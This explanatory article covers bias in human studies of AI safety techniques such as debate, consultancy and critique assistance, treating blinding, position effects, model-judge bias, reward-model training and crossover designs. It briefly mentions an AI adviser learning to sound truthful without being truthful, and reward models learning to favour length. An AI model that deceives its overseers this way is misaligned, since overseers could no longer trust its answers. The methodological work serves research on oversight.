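# Blinding, position effects and researcher allegiance in human studies of AI safety techniques

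## Human studies of safety techniques and the three ways they can be biased

In a human study of an AI safety technique, people use, judge or rate what the technique produces, and researchers measure their performance or collect their ratings. A typical study tests whether people pick the correct answer to a question more often after reading an argument between two AI systems than after hearing from only one. These studies can be biased in the same three ways as experiments on drugs or teaching methods. First, the order in which people see the material can affect their answers. Second, what participants and the staff who run and mark the study know about the conditions being compared can affect the results. Third, the researchers may have a stake in the technique, for instance because they invented it.

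### Why researchers test people

Oversight means checking what an AI system does and catching whatever is false or harmful. Software does part of the checking, but Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". People's ratings shape how models are trained, so people's mistakes can end up in the models.

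The person checking an AI system's work may also know less than the system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a potential "dependency trap", in which people most want help from AI in fields where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need that same judgement to tell whether the help is any good. Most proposed solutions split a question that is too hard for a person into pieces that a person can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that this assumes one human can judge every piece clearly and correctly. For the hardest research questions, nobody yet knows how much easier the pieces are to judge than the whole. The answer depends partly on people's abilities, so finding it requires experiments on people.

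### The techniques

In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and a judge, who usually knows less than either of them, decides who is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of two AI systems advising a traveller on a holiday, one recommending Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller can follow this exchange without having thought of passports beforehand.

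Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The judge questions the adviser and then decides. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, where a system can learn to sound truthful without being truthful.

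Critique assistance gives the person a written list of possible flaws in the work they are checking. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. Shi and colleagues, for example, trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether the answer it has just given is correct. In a human study of an interpretability tool, researchers give people the tool's output and measure whether they then understand the model or predict its behavior better.

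### The early case for experiments

Irving and Askell argued in their 2019 paper that whether techniques like these work is largely a question for psychology. If developers train an AI system on people's answers, the system learns the flaws in those answers. People answer badly when they lack the relevant knowledge, when a problem needs more computation than a person can do, or when a cognitive bias distorts their judgment. Debate might reduce all of these problems or make them worse. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would remove biases and add reasoning power if the judge was above some threshold of ability, but would amplify the biases if the judge was below it. They said that this was only an intuition, and that nobody knew which side of the threshold people fall on.

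AI systems in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with two human debaters and a human judge. They also announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists for this research. AI systems can now debate, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. But the aim is still to learn how people judge debates, and weaker AI systems are poor substitutes for human judges. In these experiments, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while results for AI judges were mixed and some became less accurate.

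Guessing how people will respond is risky too. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, with and without help from an AI system. One form of help was a shuffled list of up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. With this help, the accuracy of three-rater committees barely changed overall, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions the AI system got wrong, where human oversight is most needed. Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, so something other than the help may account for part of the drop.

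Irving and Askell were unsure whether the results of their own trials would hold for AI systems. In their game, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is, before a judge who sees only a pixel or two. The honest player usually won. However, a judge could identify the liar by telling both players to name as many details of the picture as they could in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to lie fluently at speed. An AI system might not have this difficulty, so the honest player may have won only because the liar was human. Irving and Askell held off from running a full experiment until someone had designed it more carefully.

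### One study, from recruitment to analysis

Suppose a team has spent a year developing a debate format and wants to know whether it beats consultancy. The following study and its faults are invented.

The team recruits 40 judges from an online panel. Each judge answers 20 questions, each about a different short story that the judge cannot read. Ten questions come with a debate and ten with a consultancy, and a computer randomly assigns the stories to the two formats separately for each judge. After reading each transcript, the judge picks answer A or B and writes two sentences explaining the choice.

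Bias can enter a study before any participants sign up. Over the year, the team has rewritten the debaters' instructions six times, each time after a pilot session went badly, but it wrote the consultant's instructions in an afternoon. Nobody has cheated, but the study now compares a polished version of one technique with a rough version of the other. *Researcher allegiance*, an idea familiar from psychotherapy research, is a team's prior commitment to one of the techniques it compares. It can affect any decision the team makes, from the choice of stories to the wording of the conclusions.

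The advertisement for judges reads "Help us show that debate makes AI safer". Judges who guess from this what the researchers hope to find may read the debates twice and skim the consultancies. This is a *demand effect*, a change in behaviour caused by participants' guesses about the hoped-for result. Each debate carries the heading "Verified debate" and each consultancy the heading "Single adviser (unreliable)". If the same argument persuades people more under one heading than under the other, that is a *label effect*. A member of the team runs the sessions by video call and, without intending to influence the judges, tends to say "take your time with these" before the debates. This is an example of *experimenter expectancy*, the influence of a researcher's expectations on what participants do or on what is recorded.

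Answer A always appears on the left, and its debater always speaks first. Suppose judges slightly favor whichever answer comes first, which is a *position effect*. If A were correct half the time in both debates and consultancies, this would help judges about as often as it hurt them. But a software bug has made A correct in 70% of debates and only 50% of consultancies, so the position effect raises accuracy in debates even though nobody is judging any better.

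The team also gives every judge the ten consultancies first, because that was easier to program. By the time the debates begin, the judges have had ten rounds of practice at noticing when an adviser has quoted a line out of context, which could make them more accurate. They may also be tired, which would make them less accurate. Both are *sequence effects*, changes in people's responses caused by what they did or saw earlier. Randomly assigning stories to formats doesn't prevent these effects, because it doesn't change the order in which judges see the formats.

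A computer marks the A and B choices against an answer key, so the researchers' hopes can't affect those scores. The written explanations are more open to bias because two members of the team score them from 0 to 10 in a spreadsheet that has a column for the format. A scorer may give a vague sentence the benefit of the doubt when it follows a debate.

The last bias can enter during the analysis. Three judges finished suspiciously fast, and the analyst has to decide whether to exclude them. Debate leads consultancy by 8 percentage points if they are excluded and by 10 if they are kept. Either choice is defensible, but the analyst can see which one favors debate. The team keeps the three judges and publishes its result that judges were correct 75% of the time with debate and 65% with consultancy.

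### True effect, bias and chance

The 10-point difference is a sum:

measured difference = true effect + bias + chance

The true effect is what debate does for judges like those in the study on similar questions. Bias is error, in either direction, caused by how the team designed and ran the study. Chance error comes from who happened to sign up, which stories they got and which of their guesses happened to be right. In its handbook, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, separates bias from chance by imagining the same study run many times. Bias is the error that would remain in the average of all the runs, while chance errors differ from one run to the next.

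Because the study is invented, we can set its true effect at 4 points, its bias at 5 and its luck at 1. A real team would see only the total. Recruiting more judges would typically reduce the luck but leave the bias unchanged. Each judge's score is their accuracy in ten debates minus their accuracy in ten consultancies. With so few questions, luck in answering alone gives that score a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25/10 + 0.65 × 0.35/10), or about 20 percentage points. The average over *n* judges has a standard error (its typical distance from the value it would settle on with endless judges) of 20/√*n* points.

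| Judges | Standard error | Bias | Typical 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.2 points | 5 points | 2.8 to 15.2 |
| 400 | 1.0 points | 5 points | 7.0 to 11.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.3 points | 5 points | 8.4 to 9.6 |

The intervals centre on 9, the true effect plus the bias. With 40 judges, the interval is too wide to be very useful, though it contains the true effect of 4. With 4,000 judges, the team would publish a precise figure more than twice the true effect. A second team that copied the design would get about the same figure and might call it a successful replication.

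Bias can also make a technique look worse than it is. If tiredness outweighed practice and every other effect, so that the net bias lowered accuracy in the debates by 5 points, a real benefit of 4 points would look like a 1-point harm. Faults can also cancel out, and nobody could tell this from the accuracy figures.

Reducing the bias requires changes to the design, such as random assignment. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a reporting guideline for randomised medical trials, proper randomisation eliminates selection bias, so neither condition starts with a systematic advantage in the people or items assigned to it. In the invented study, random assignment prevents the easy stories from being systematically assigned to debate, but it doesn't address the bias from the headings, the advertisement or the spreadsheet.

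### Two meanings of "blinded"

In medicine, the standard defence against bias from what people know is blinding. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guideline for trial protocols, defines blinding as keeping the group assignment hidden after allocation. The CONSORT commentary credits its first use to Benjamin Franklin, who blindfolded people so that they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a fashionable 18th-century healing technique. His subjects could know all about mesmerism, but not whether they were receiving it at that moment.

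Debate researchers also use "blinded" to mean that the judge cannot read the source text. The prompt that Michael and colleagues gave their AI debaters includes the sentence "The judge has been blinded to the story", as a reason to quote from it. The judge can still see whether one adviser is arguing or two. Hiding the story is *information blinding*. It creates the gap in knowledge that stands in for the gap between a person and a more capable AI system, and without it there would be nothing to test. Researchers can check that it worked by looking at the judges' starting odds. In 91% of these debates the odds were between 45% and 55%, so the judges could infer almost nothing from the question alone. *Condition blinding* hides which technique a case belongs to, and it protects against label effects, demand effects and generous marking. A debate paper can truthfully describe its judges as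 blinded when they have only information blinding, which does not protect against these biases.

Condition blinding can cover several groups of people. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* lists as many as 11 in a medical trial, including the people who write the manuscript, but four are enough for the invented study.

- **The participant.** The judges cannot help noticing whether they have one adviser or two. The team could still keep them from learning which format it favours, or, by giving each judge only one format, that a second format exists.
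- **The session staff.** Software could deliver all the instructions, and a helper who deals with technical problems has no need to see the judge's screen.
- **The rater.** Deleting the format column takes a second. The explanations themselves are harder to clean, because a judge who writes "the second debater convinced me" has given the format away.
- **The analyst.** A colleague can rename the two formats X and Y until the analyst has decided what to do about the three fast judges.

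The term "double blind" does not specify which of these people were unaware of the condition. The CONSORT commentary cites a survey of the researchers who ran 200 trials described this way. They had blinded 18 different combinations of people, and in about one trial in five they had not blinded the participants, the healthcare providers or the data collectors. The commentary recommends naming each group and stating what it knew. A report of the invented study would therefore have to say that the judges, the staff, the raters and the analyst all knew the condition.

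## Position effects in side-by-side comparisons

Many human studies show people two pieces of AI output side by side and ask which is better. If one method's output always appears in the same position, any tendency to favour that position counts in the method's favour. Suppose a team wants to know whether writers produce better summaries with a critique tool, and its web page always puts the summaries written with the tool on the left. Even if the two sets are equally good, raters who slightly favour the left side will make the tool's summaries seem better. No later analysis can correct this, because a vote is recorded the same way whether the rater preferred the summary or the left side.

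### The Bradley–Terry model and its order term

How slight a lean is enough? The usual way to work this out is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a positive number called its strength. If option *i* has strength *a* and option *j* has strength *b*, then

P(*i* beats *j*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one option beats another depends only on the ratio of their strengths. An option of strength 3 beats one of strength 2 in 60% of comparisons, and the same is true of strengths 30 and 20. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) traces this kind of analysis back to work by Thurstone and Zermelo in the 1920s. AI leaderboards now use the model to turn thousands of votes into a ranking.

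The formula takes no account of where the options appear. Davidson and Beaver published a version in 1977 that does. If *i* comes first, then

P(*i* beats *j*) = *g·a* / (*g·a* + *b*)

where *g* is the advantage of being first. A *g* of 1 means that order makes no difference, and a *g* below 1 means that the option in second place benefits. In sport the same term represents home advantage, and Firth (2005), in *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, describes software that can fit it.

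If the two summaries are equally good and *g* is 1.2, the one on the left wins 1.2/2.2, or 54.5%, of the time. After 1,000 comparisons with the new tool's summaries always on the left, the team would typically report a win rate of 54.5% with a 95% interval of about 51.5% to 57.6%. The interval excludes 50%, so the tool would appear to work. The same bias toward the left can also hide a real improvement. If the team had put the new summaries on the right, those summaries would have needed to be 1.2 times as strong as the old ones to win half the time.

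Now suppose the new summaries really are better, with *a*/*b* = 1.5. Without any position effect they would win 60% of the time. With *g* = 1.2 they win 64.3% when they come first (odds of 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8) and 55.6% when they come second (odds of 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25). On the scale of log-odds, being first adds ln *g* and being second subtracts it, so averaging the two cancels the position effect:

(ln 1.8 + ln 1.25) / 2 = ln 1.5

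This recovers the true ratio of 1.5 exactly. Half the difference between the two log-odds gives the size of the position effect, ln 1.2. The team can't recover either value if it shows only one order.

### Stockings, chopsticks and survey lists

The best-known demonstration of a position effect in people is a study published in 1977, in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani report in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* that the pairs got 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, from left to right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when Nisbett and Wilson asked directly. So asking raters at the end of a study whether the order influenced them isn't much use.

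Identical stockings are an extreme case, because shoppers have no difference in quality to guide them. The direction of the effect has also varied between studies. As Nakajima and colleagues recount, Christenfeld found in 1995 that supermarket shoppers in California took 52% of items from the middle of three identical rows, and a 2005 study with athletic socks found that people favoured the right only when they were in a hurry. Nakajima and colleagues' own counts in Japanese supermarkets favoured the right. Where a product filled two rows, shoppers had taken 738 items from the right-hand row and 620 from the left, a ratio of 1.19, which is almost the same as the invented *g* of 1.2 above.

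In an earlier experiment that suggests a cause, researchers from the same laboratory wrapped a blood-pressure cuff around one of each participant's arms, supposedly for monitoring, so that they would pick items from a shelf with the other hand. People using their right hand took 62% of items from the rightmost of four rows, while people using their left hand took 63% from the leftmost. At least on that shelf, the apparent preference came mostly from ease of reach.

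Effects in questionnaires tend to be smaller. *Eliminating order effects in association tasks*, a paper from the polling company Ipsos, cites a 1951 finding that, compared with being in the middle of a list, an answer gained an average of six percentage points when it was near the top and two when it was near the bottom. The paper also lists reports of order effects in paired product tests, where people typically taste two foods one after the other and say which they prefer.

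### Human votes on AI output

Chatbot Arena, a public website, is the best-known source of human votes on AI systems. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes before learning which models they were. Software chooses the models and assigns them to sides at random. Anonymity prevents the models' reputations from swaying the vote, and random sides prevent a habit of picking the left answer from favouring any one model. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the site is free, requires no registration and does not pay its users. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a version for programming that also keeps the models anonymous and shows neither answer until both are ready, because users might otherwise favour the faster model.

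This design protects the ranking from a position effect but doesn't measure how large the effect is. Measuring it requires counting the votes for each side, and few researchers seem to have published that count. The few direct measurements of position effects in people's judgments of AI output differ widely.

The largest position effect comes from Copilot Arena, a code editor extension that shows programmers two suggested completions, one above the other. Programmers press Tab to accept the top one or Shift and Tab together to accept the bottom one, and the accepted completion counts as a vote. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users and randomised which model's completion appeared on top. Users chose the top completion 86% of the time, which differences in model quality can't explain because the order was random.

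Chi and colleagues suspected that users favored the top completion because its keystroke was easier, but users took a median of 6 seconds to accept it, which is too slow for a reflex. They took 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. When users chose the bottom completion, they took longer if the two completions were similar, as expected if they were comparing them. Votes for the top completion showed no such pattern. Six seconds is long enough to read one completion, find it acceptable and press Tab, so many votes for the top completion may not be comparisons. For this reason, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the data, keeps only the votes for the bottom completion. The "correct" answer is then always the second one shown, so a model judge that saw the pairs in their original order could get a perfect score by always answering "second".

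An 86% share corresponds to a *g* of about 6, which is large enough to distort results even when the order is random. A model 1.5 times as strong as its rival would win 90% of votes when on top and 20% when underneath, which averages to 55% instead of 60%. A Bradley–Terry fit without an order term would turn that 55% into a strength ratio of about 1.2. Chi and colleagues fitted their leaderboard without this term, which should leave the ranking unchanged but make the gaps between models look smaller than they are. They could have added the term with one extra parameter, since they had recorded which model was on top.

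Paid annotators show a much weaker lean, if they show one at all. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks, Response 1 won 36.5%, and the rest averaged out to a tie. Most of the gap came from "slightly better" ratings, which favored Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%. A position effect could produce this pattern, but Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often. The vote shares alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

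*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of AI answers in several languages, tested for position effects more cleanly by repeating a random 10% of the comparisons with the two answers swapped. People gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average, and neither option attracted noticeably more votes overall.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined three sets of human preferences and report that people chose Response B almost exactly half the time. This figure does not measure position effects, because the researchers shuffled the answers into A and B after people had voted. The shuffle would have removed any position effect in the original votes and produced a result of about 50% however people had voted.

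The difference in position effects between *PARIKSHA* and Copilot Arena seems to come more from the interface than from human nature. Someone asked to compare two answers probably reads both, while a programmer in the middle of a job wants working code and may stop at the first acceptable completion. Judges in a safety study could behave like either, depending on the pay, the length of the material and how tedious the task is, so it is safest to measure the effect in the study itself.

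### Language models as judges

Researchers know far more about position effects in language models than in people, and models now do much of the judging that people used to do. Models are easy to test because they can judge the same pair twice without remembering the first time. In a *swap test*, the researcher has the model judge two answers, then reverses their order and repeats the test in a fresh session. A judge that responds only to content picks the same answer both times.

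An early example is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which showed pairs of summaries to three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, each pair in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In those cases, the largest model chose the first summary 94% of the time.

The most extensive study is by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, who ran swap tests on 15 models, with over 150,000 evaluations across 22 tasks. They used three measures:

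- *Repetition stability* is how often a judge repeats its most common verdict when it gets exactly the same prompt several times. If this is low, a changed verdict after a swap may be random.
- *Position consistency* is the share of pairs for which the same answer wins in both orders.
- *Preference fairness* runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to +1 for one that always picks the last, with 0 meaning no lean either way.

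Most capable judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, so chance does not explain the bias. On MTBench, a set of conversational questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a position consistency of 0.82. Claude 3 Haiku had 0.57 there and only 0.23 on DevBench, a set of software tasks. The direction of the bias also varied. GPT-4 had almost no preference on MTBench (0.02) but favoured the first answer on DevBench (−0.13), so a correction based on one task could increase the bias on another. GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency fell from 0.70 to 0.34 when it had three answers to choose from.

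We can put vote shares and swap tests on roughly the same scale. If the order is random and one position gets a share *s* of the votes, swapping the order must change the verdict for at least 2*s* − 1 of the pairs. The true figure can be higher because pairs that flip in opposite directions cancel out in the vote share.

| Judge | Lean | Pairs whose verdict depends on order |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, Chi and colleagues | 86% for the top completion | at least 72% |
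| People, *PARIKSHA* | none noticeable | under 10% |
| GPT-4 on MTBench, Shi, Ma and colleagues | almost none | 18% |
| Claude 3 Haiku on DevBench, Shi, Ma and colleagues | strongly towards the second answer | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Wedgwood and colleagues | 61.2% for the second answer | at least 22% |
| GPT-5.1, Wedgwood and colleagues | 53.1% for the second answer | at least 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Wedgwood and colleagues | 52.1% for the second answer | at least 4% |

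The last three rows, which come from 27,734 pairs, show that the problem persisted in the models of late 2025. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey found that eight models together chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Telling a model to be fair doesn't reliably help. With one style of label in the same study, an explicit instruction to avoid position bias increased the lean to the second option by more than 5 percentage points. Changing the labels or the wording could also move the preference by 5 to 10 points. The labels "A" and "B" may therefore be a source of bias separate from left and right position.

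Position effects should matter most when the answers are hard to tell apart, and Shi, Ma and colleagues found that consistency rose with the gap in quality. But this result follows partly from how they calculated the gap. They measured how far a model's win rate was from 50%, and counted every inconsistent pair as half a win for each side. A judge that flips on every pair therefore produces a gap of zero, and in two-way comparisons consistency is always at least twice the gap.

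*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) provides better evidence because the researchers controlled the difficulty themselves. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The bias was nearly absent when the models could read a passage containing the answer. It grew when the researchers removed the passage, and grew sharply when they replaced both answers with irrelevant ones. If people are similar, position effects will be strongest in the studies that matter for oversight, where judges lack the knowledge to tell which answer is right. That similarity is not a safe assumption, though, because models and people may favor a position for quite different reasons.

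A position effect can even reverse direction depending on the quality of the options. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between similar résumés, and between similar paint colours for a child's room. The models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, though the point at which they switched varied by model. A single *g* cannot describe such a judge, and a team that measured *g* on its best outputs would correct its worst ones in the wrong direction.

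Yin and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of judge that look identical in a swap test. One has no preference and defaults to the first option, which does little harm. The other has a real preference that the position effect overrides. In their illustration, option *b* is worth 5.1 to the judge and option *a* is worth 5, but being first adds 0.2. The judge then picks whichever comes first, and the swap test reports a tie even though *b* is better. To detect such preferences, they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and asked many times. With some noise added to the illustration, *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, so it wins more often overall. In the paint experiments, this method revealed a real preference in 8 of 12 combinations of model and quality level that had looked like ties. Human raters differ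 from one another and from one day to the next, so a crowd of them presumably supplies this kind of noise without any such adjustment.

### Randomising, balancing and showing both orders

There are three common ways to deal with position, and they do different jobs.

*Randomising* means choosing the order at random for each comparison, as Khan and colleagues did with answer positions in their 2024 debate experiments. This gives no method a systematic advantage, but one may still appear first more often by chance. In 100 comparisons, the new method will usually appear first between 40 and 60 times. If it is 1.5 times as strong as its rival, appearing first 60 times instead of 50 raises its expected win rate by less than 1 percentage point when *g* is 1.2, and by about 7 points when *g* is 6, as in Copilot Arena.

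*Balancing* removes this luck by putting each method first exactly half the time. The balance has to hold within each condition, not just overall. The software bug in the invented debate study would still favour debate if answer A were correct in 70% of debates and 30% of consultancies, even though that comes to half of all cases. Ideally each judge's own set of cases is balanced too, because some judges may lean towards one position much more than others. Each answer in a debate also has two kinds of position, its place on the screen and its debater's turn to speak. If the left-hand debater always opens, researchers can't tell the two effects apart.

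Showing each pair in both orders gives the most information because it reveals which verdicts depend on order, but it doubles the number of judgments. The human experiments in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) used 15 pairs of outputs for each instruction and then the same 15 reversed. People may also remember their previous answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make the position effect look smaller than it is. Researchers can instead give the reversed pair to somebody else. They can still average the log-odds over the group, but they no longer know whether any one person would have changed their mind. Repeating a random tenth of the pairs, as in *PARIKSHA*, is a compromise that adds few judgments.

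None of this helps when a judge ignores the content. If the first option wins every time, an option's log-odds of winning are infinite in one order and minus infinite in the other, so their average is undefined. Yin and colleagues warn for a related reason that averaging or randomising cannot be relied on to correct a model's position bias, because the procedure treats the two options equally but may produce a tie when one is better.

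Longer lists need a different approach because five answers have 120 possible orders. Shi, Ma and colleagues rotated their lists of three so that each answer took each place once. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes a simpler solution, which is to randomize the order for every judgment. Across 15,000 rankings of five answers by AI judges, the chance of ranking first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on an answer's position. Without position bias, the chance would be 20% for every position.

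### What a reward model learns from biased votes

Position effects can outlast the study in which they arise, because developers also use side-by-side votes to train AI systems. They first train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, and then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. As Wang and colleagues set it out, the standard method adjusts the scores to minimise

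loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

where *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ is the answer the annotator chose, *y*₂ is the one they rejected, *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with each answer's strength equal to *e* raised to the power of its score.

A reward model of this kind scores one answer at a time, without its position on the screen as an input, so it can't learn that first is better. What it learns from the votes depends on how the annotators' employer arranged the answers. If the order was random, votes cast out of habit act as noise and shrink the differences between scores. With *a*/*b* = 1.5, the scores should differ by ln 1.5, or 0.41. A *g* of 1.2 leaves this difference almost unchanged, while a *g* of 6 cuts it to about 0.20.

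A fixed order does more damage. Suppose the first answer always comes from a newer model, whose answers are longer than the other model's but equally good. With *g* = 1.2, the newer model still wins 54.5% of the votes, and training raises its scores by ln 1.2, or 0.18, relative to the other's. Length is one of the few differences between the two sets of answers, so the reward model may learn to reward length. A developer who later notices that the AI system has become long-winded would have little reason to suspect that the order of the answers was the cause.

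Some reward models read both answers in a single prompt, so they can learn to favor an answer because of its position. Wang and colleagues tried training models of this type with an added copy of each example, in which the answers were swapped and the label was changed to match. This stops the reward model from learning that annotators usually prefer Response 2, but it doesn't correct the annotators' votes. If an annotator chose the worse answer because of its position, the data now contain that mistake in both orders.

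Position can also bias AI-generated votes. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an AI annotator agreed with the human choice 63.03% of the time when the answer people preferred came first and 69.30% when it came second, so its apparent accuracy depended partly on the order of the answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes one remedy, rewarding AI judges during training both for being correct and for giving the same verdict in either order. Rewarding consistency alone would not be enough, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also give the same verdict in either order.

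## Sequence effects across tasks and conditions

Randomising which answer appears on the left deals with position effects within a single comparison, but practice and fatigue build up over a whole session, and some people start looking for shortcuts. Kreuter and colleagues reported in 2011 that survey respondents give incorrect answers to lighten the burden of a questionnaire. Early experience can also anchor later judgements, so someone who catches an AI system in several mistakes at the start may keep doubting it after it improves. When people work under two conditions in turn, habits or suspicions from the first can carry over into the second.

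### How practice passes for a benefit

Suppose four judges each answer 50 questions with consultancy and then 50 different questions with debate. The two formats are equally good, but practice adds 8 percentage points to each judge's accuracy in the second half.

| Judge | A, first half | B, second half | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 60% | +8 |
| 2 | 58% | 66% | +8 |
| 3 | 62% | 70% | +8 |
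| 4 | 68% | 76% | +8 |
| Average | 60% | 68% | +8 |

When all judges use consultancy before debate, their scores can't separate a real benefit of debate from the effect of practice, even if every judge does better with debate. A 2025 debate experiment by Rahman and colleagues used this fixed order.

The usual remedy is the AB/BA design, or crossover. A random half of the judges do A then B, and the rest do B then A. Suppose debate now has a true benefit of 4 points and practice still adds 8.

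| Group | First half | Second half | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | A: 60% | B: 72% | +12 |
| BA | B: 64% | A: 68% | −4 |

The average of +12 and −4 is 4, which is the true benefit. Half the difference between them is 8, which is the practice effect. Averaging also cancels the effect of fatigue, provided fatigue lowers judges' accuracy by the same amount in both formats.

### When carry-over is unequal

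Now suppose that judges learn from debates to check whether an adviser has quoted a line out of context. They keep this habit in the consultancies that follow, where it adds a further 6 points to their accuracy. They learn nothing comparable from consultancy. The BA group then scores 74% with consultancy instead of 68%, so its difference is −10. The average of +12 and −10 is 1, so debate appears to have almost no benefit, because the habit judges learned from it also raised their consultancy scores.

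In general, if *d* is the true benefit of B, *c*₁ is the carry-over from A into B and *c*₂ is the carry-over from B into A, then

measured benefit = *d* + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/2

Equal carry-over cancels, just as practice does. Unequal carry-over leaves half the difference behind, however many judges take part.

The bias can be large. In one experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 197 people looked at images of tissue samples and decided from the balance of dark and light cells whether each showed an invented disease. They did 40 samples with advice from a supposed AI system and 40 without, in one order or the other. The advice was always wrong for one kind of sample, which appeared ten times in each phase. These are the error rates on that kind of sample:

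| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice, then none | 37% | 33% |
| No advice, then AI advice | 7% | 37% |

People who started with the AI system went on making its mistakes after the researchers had switched it off and told them so. Working alone first did not protect people from the bad advice, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. In the first phase alone, the advice raised errors by 30 points. An AB/BA average gives (4 + 30)/2, or 17 points, little more than half as much. Vicente and Matute were studying carry-over, but a team that only wanted to know how harmful the advice was could have published the 17-point figure. Caution about the AI system may weaken this carry-over. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), which also follows an assisted phase with an unassisted one, reports that warnings reduce it.

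Medical researchers deal with carry-over by waiting for the first drug to leave the body, which they call a washout period. Waiting doesn't remove a skill in the same way. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, note that participants would have to unlearn the technique they had just used. They reviewed 67 experiments from papers that cited a set of guidelines on analysing crossovers. Only three experiments had a washout period, and only two included carry-over in the statistical model. Some researchers wrote that the design itself had dealt with carry-over. Practice elsewhere is probably worse, since all these papers cited guidelines that explain the problem.

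Researchers can check for unequal carry-over by adding each judge's two scores and comparing the groups. In the invented example, the AB group totals 60 + 72 = 132 and the BA group 64 + 74 = 138, and the gap of 6 is the unequal carry-over. But the check compares different people, so a small study could easily miss a carry-over of 6 points. The safest estimate then uses only the first half of the study, which discards half the data.

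### Four conditions

With four conditions there are 24 possible orders, too many for most studies. A balanced Latin square needs only four. If A is consultancy, B is debate, C is a written critique and D is no help at all, the team assigns a quarter of the judges to each row:

| Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
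| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each condition appears once in every column, so practice and fatigue affect all four equally. Each also comes immediately after every other condition exactly once. In a simple rotation (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), by contrast, B comes immediately after A in three of the four rows.

Balancing the order spreads carry-over across conditions but doesn't remove it. If debate adds 6 points to whatever follows it, consultancy, critique and no help each gain 6 points in one row out of four, or 1.5 on average. Debate never follows itself, so it gains nothing, and the study understates its benefit by 1.5 points, half the error of the AB/BA design. Because each condition directly follows every other, the team can also estimate carry-over and subtract it, as long as it lasts for only one condition.

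### The order of questions and items

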